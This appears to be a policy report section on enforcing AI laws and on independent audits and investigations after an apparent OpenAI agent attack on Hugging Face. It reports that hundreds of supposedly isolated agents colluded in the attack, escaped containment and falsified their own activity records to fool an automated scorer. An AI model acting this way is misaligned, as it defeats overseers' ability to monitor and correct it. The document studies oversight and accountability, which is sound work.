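The newer AI laws are less consistent about whether repeat violations increase the penalty. SB 53 ties its penalty to the severity of the violation and does not mention earlier ones. The EU AI Act lists the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement as factors in setting fines, but not its recurrence. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

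All these rules count repeated violations of the law rather than repeated failures. Under most of them, Grok's three prompt failures in 2025 would not count unless an authority had established that the first was illegal. A broken promise to the public does not automatically count either. Under the DSA and the AI Act, however, the Commission can make a company's commitments legally binding. If X had made a binding commitment about Grok's images, the Commission could have punished X for breaking it without starting a new investigation into the original failure.

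This table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Authority | What it can compel | Maximum sanction | Furthest step taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general, under consumer and nuisance law | Documents and testimony; changes to testing, through a court | $2,500 per violation for each defendant, plus repayment of profits | Sued OpenAI on November 16 |
| California, under SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation | Decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold |
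| Ofcom, under the Online Safety Act | Information and changes to a service | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher; a court can also block the service | Finished gathering evidence on X; no finding yet |
| European Commission, under the DSA | Information, inspections and urgent temporary measures | 6% of worldwide turnover | Opened formal proceedings against X over Grok; no decision yet |
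| European Commission, under the AI Act | Information, access to models, and restrictions or recalls | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Received OpenAI's report on the German wiki |
| Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony | Usually an order first, then more than $50,000 per violation of it | Confirmed an inquiry into several developers |
| Arizona attorney general | Evidence for a criminal case | $1 million for a company convicted of a felony | Confirmed a criminal investigation; no charges |
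| Australian parliament | Testimony from witnesses in Australia | None for the incident itself; up to A$25,000 for a company in contempt | Held a hearing on October 6 |

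## What can audits and independent investigations add?

Before California sued OpenAI, outside researchers invited by the company had studied the attack on Hugging Face in OpenAI's offices. People use "evaluation", "audit" and "investigation" almost interchangeably for this kind of work, but they are different jobs.

Suppose a developer's test agents escape, the developer promises better monitoring, and the agents escape again. Outsiders could then do any of the following:

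| Outside check | What the outsiders do | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Run the new model in a secure test environment | Does the model still try to escape? |
| Audit of company practice | Compare the company's records with its promises | Did the company do the monitoring it promised? |
| Incident investigation | Read the logs and question staff about the second escape | What caused it, and who had been warned? |
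| Court-appointed monitor | Inspect the company regularly and report to a judge | Is the company obeying the court's order? |

The outside assessments that developers have invited are mostly model evaluations. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of models that confirm safety claims or add evidence about them. A good evaluation can show that a model rarely tries to escape, but it can't show whether anyone at the company would notice an attempt.

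An audit can check whether staff follow OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts. An auditor could draw 60 of these alerts at random and check whether staff had either shown the alarm to be false or paused the activity in time. If staff had followed the rule in all 60, they probably break it less than 5% of the time. The auditor would need the full list of alerts, because a company that picked the sample could leave out cases where staff broke the rule.

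A monitor stays for years and can report problems to a judge or prosecutor. Courts usually appoint monitors only after a judgment or settlement, and companies try to avoid them, as Boeing did in 2025.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They published their report on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own. Their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

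*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms the two sides agreed on July 29. The three investigators could answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question to be included.

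The agreement excluded most of what a regulator would want to know after repeated warnings. The investigators could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI's fixes were adequate. OpenAI also limited the investigation to June 26 to July 13, which left out the May message boards and the later attack on its own systems. The June 27 alert fell within those dates, but none of the seven questions covered what staff did about it.

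OpenAI gave the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to the model either.

The return visits made the findings much more reliable. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample makes it seem that nearly every agent joined the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by whether the agent had used the main message board. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted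 for well over 95% of the board's activity.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. Every case they found was a small, obvious experiment, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the test's automated scorer, not people. But the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler falsification. Future investigators will therefore need records that agents cannot alter, and should not assume that a transcript is accurate.

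The investigators did not verify OpenAI's own report. They had not seen it before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI also drew on their work when writing it, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate inquiries would be.

Their biggest practical problem was the amount of material. They relied on AI agents to read most of it, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)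 concludes that this was "not exactly a complete study".

That is true, but three people could not have read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days (a token is a word or part of one). A team with more resources could have a rival developer's model analyse the same transcripts, then have people read a random sample of the ones where the two models disagreed.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators were allowed to say whether it had removed anything important, and they reported that it had done so only where they noted it, such as in the account of how the main model was trained and used. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* adds that they worried about deterring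 developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced their drafting and redaction decisions.

METR and Redwood took no payment, so money doesn't explain that caution. But they depended on OpenAI for access, and would need its permission to investigate the next incident. One reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. Another, answering a separate complaint about the narrow scope, pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return when their first access proved inadequate. Both points are fair. The report is still the best evidence the public has about what the agents did, though it contains almost nothing about what OpenAI's managers did.

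### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, whose staff it calls embedded assessors. Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it will have access to | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports |
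| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests of trained models are good enough | Selected models, test results, safety documents and some researchers | Findings, but not about models used only inside OpenAI |
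| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, with about eight more weeks planned for early 2027, when Transluce would study how test results affect decisions to release a model. METR can set its own priorities within a single training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still has no agreed scope.

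Apollo's terms leave OpenAI with substantial control. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), it agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may talk only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

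If an approved employee tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning, Apollo can publish the claim only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This right is valuable because repeated refusals would be informative, but it helps only if the employee was willing to talk.

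Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the METR and Redwood investigation. Mowshowitz reports that the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information with outside safety collaborators. Remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

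Mowshowitz considers the four organisations good choices and their projects worthwhile, but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Transluce's planned work on release decisions would come closest. In the terms used above, OpenAI has paid for several model evaluations and some checks on its testing, but not an audit of whether it keeps its promises.

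### Who controls what evaluators publish?

The agreements followed a public promise. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. His first proposed step was for each company to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company did what it claimed (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

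Anthropic's CEO compared the outside assessors to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have desks, badges and company computers, and would publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely made it look bad. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

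Less than a month later, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, one of whom said Anthropic's position had begun to shift by October 8. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its existing evaluators controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

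Anthropic's exception is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A new evaluator is likely to be the most independent, and the right to approve its reports gives the company editorial control, even if the company seldom uses it.

Companies reasonably worry about secrets, since an evaluator who has seen how one laboratory trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival. But a company can remove technical details without approving the conclusions, and it has no good reason to stop evaluators from disclosing that it removed something. OpenAI has been inconsistent about this. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood also reviewed its monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the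 redactions. They could disclose redactions in the Hugging Face investigation, and Apollo will also be able to explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter from evaluators that sets minimum conditions, including control of their own findings and protection from retaliation. Some evaluators have published their own rules. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, promises to disclose which model versions it could use and to say publicly if its access was inadequate. Readers can judge a report better if its authors follow such rules, but an evaluator can't enforce them against a company that chooses another evaluator.

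### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies can no longer choose their own auditors. Since the 1990s, heavily polluting factories there had been required to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

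Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on 473 factories over two years. They randomly put about half under new rules:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, not from the factory;
- independent engineers went back to some factories, without warning the auditors, and repeated the measurements;
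- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so their incentives explain the difference better than their skill or character.

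The factories also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Factories had good reason to cut pollution, since the regulator could close one that greatly exceeded the limits. The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

The finding about incentives probably carries over to AI, because AI developers also choose their evaluators. But paying evaluators from a central pool would help less in AI than it did in Gujarat, because METR and Redwood already refuse payment for this kind of work and still depend on the developer for access. Someone other than the developer would have to choose the evaluator and guarantee access. Random assignment also requires many competent auditors, which Gujarat had and AI does not, although a public body could choose from a short approved list.

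Repeat checks would also be harder for AI models than for chimney emissions. Two engineers can measure a chimney's emissions with the same instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. Nobody has agreed on a unit for a model's tendency to deceive, so two good evaluators might honestly disagree. Repeat checks would work better for records. A second auditor could re-examine a random tenth of the alerts the first one reviewed, or rerun the same prompts on a preserved version of the model.

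### What is required and what is voluntary

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading developers signed in September 2026, lists independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. But the accord is one page long, is not legally binding, and does not specify how companies should conduct the evaluations.

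California legislators have proposed several alternatives. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, would have created a public register of AI auditors, set rules on their conflicts of interest and let people report their misconduct. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to undergo yearly audits.

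The EU's Digital Services Act already requires audits, though of large platforms such as X and not of AI developers as such.

| Measure | Who chooses the auditor | Who sees the findings | Must anyone act on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer, in practice | The accord sets no rule | No |
| SB 813, as introduced | The developer, from organisations the state has approved | The certifying organisation, which reports to the state | A developer that falls short can lose its certificate and its legal defence |
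| AB 1405, as introduced | Whoever commissions the audit | The client | No |
| SB 1047, vetoed | The developer | The public, with redactions; the attorney general on request | The attorney general could sue over violations |
| Digital Services Act | The platform | The Commission, and the public with redactions | The platform must adopt the recommendations within a month or explain why not |

In every row of the table, the company has at least some choice of auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The Digital Services Act has the best rule on what happens after an audit, because a platform that rejects a recommendation must give reasons that the Commission can examine.

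Some developers now say they want compulsory checks. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic backed transparency bills in several states, including Illinois's SB 315, but by June 2026 Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. He called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and a government agency able to block dangerous models. These measures would cover models before release but would not necessarily lead to an investigation after something went wrong.

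### A permanent investigator

GovAI published a set of proposals for such investigations in September 2026. It notes that the EU does not require an outside investigation even when a developer reports a serious incident. It recommends that governments:

1. require developers to report near misses;
2. include incidents during training, testing and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
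4. make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is running it;
5. specify which records developers must keep;
6. pilot legal protection for early and candid reports;
7. require a plan to fix each failure, check that the developer carries it out, and share the lessons with the industry.

The first two would have brought the Hugging Face attack under California's reporting law. The fifth would address a problem Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI, where they had to reconstruct the times of individual agent actions because the company could not supply them. The seventh matters most for repeated failures, because someone would check a repair before the next incident tested it.

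The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a similar proposal from METR. Companies would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would ideally investigate the most serious ones or review the companies' own investigations.

Reformers often cite the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as a model for independent investigations. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a similar National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016. The NTSB investigates transport accidents, can demand records and testimony, and publishes the probable cause with recommendations. It can't fine a company or ground an aircraft, but the Department of Transportation must respond to its recommendations within 90 days. Federal law keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to fear a frank account. Manufacturers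 supply experts to its investigations but can't send their lawyers.

The NTSB has already investigated a failure involving AI. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a video on her phone. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers, and found that the software had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. If the company had blamed only the driver, its explanation would have covered the immediate cause but left out these other failures.

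Computing had a weaker version of such a body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. It investigated how hackers linked to China had broken into Microsoft's email service in 2023. Microsoft had published a post that September giving a likely root cause. In November it told the board that the post was inaccurate, but it did not correct the post until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Outside investigators can press a company to correct its account in this way. But the board was easy to get rid of because it had no law of its own to protect it, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

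An AI board would have to work faster than the NTSB, which often takes more than a year to finish a report. It could publish basic facts within a month, as the NTSB does, and order the developer to preserve the model involved so that investigators could test it later.

### Too few auditors, and reports that nobody acts on

Few people can do the technical work that audits and investigations require. One organization, METR, has taken part in OpenAI's incident investigation, the review of its monitoring and the November agreements. Reuters reports that developers have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but worsen the shortage of evaluators.

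The shortage is less severe for audits of company practice. Ordinary auditors can check whether staff answered alerts on time or whether a required test took place, and leave assessing the models to specialists. They still need demanding criteria, or they could accept an AI company's paperwork as easily as PwC accepted Facebook's.

Specialists may have conflicts of interest too. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is reassuring about Goodfire, but an evaluator that hopes to be bought by the company it is assessing has a strong reason to be lenient. Banning such deals for a year or two after an assessment would remove much of that incentive.

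Trade secrets are a better reason to control how outsiders access information than to deny them access. During the monitoring review, OpenAI escorted the evaluators and kept the computers they used on its premises. A government that wanted the full 61-page report could require a confidential copy and leave the public with the summary.

The hardest problem is getting anyone to act. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. In a second Gujarat experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and her colleagues helped the regulator roughly double its factory inspections. Average pollution barely changed, largely because the extra inspections seldom found violations extreme enough for the regulator to punish.

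The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can delay a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), though the public doesn't know when or why it made the requests. Agreements with assessors could require OpenAI to give the committee the assessors' full reports and to publish, within a month, which recommendations it accepted and why it rejected the others. The same assessors could then test the repairs.
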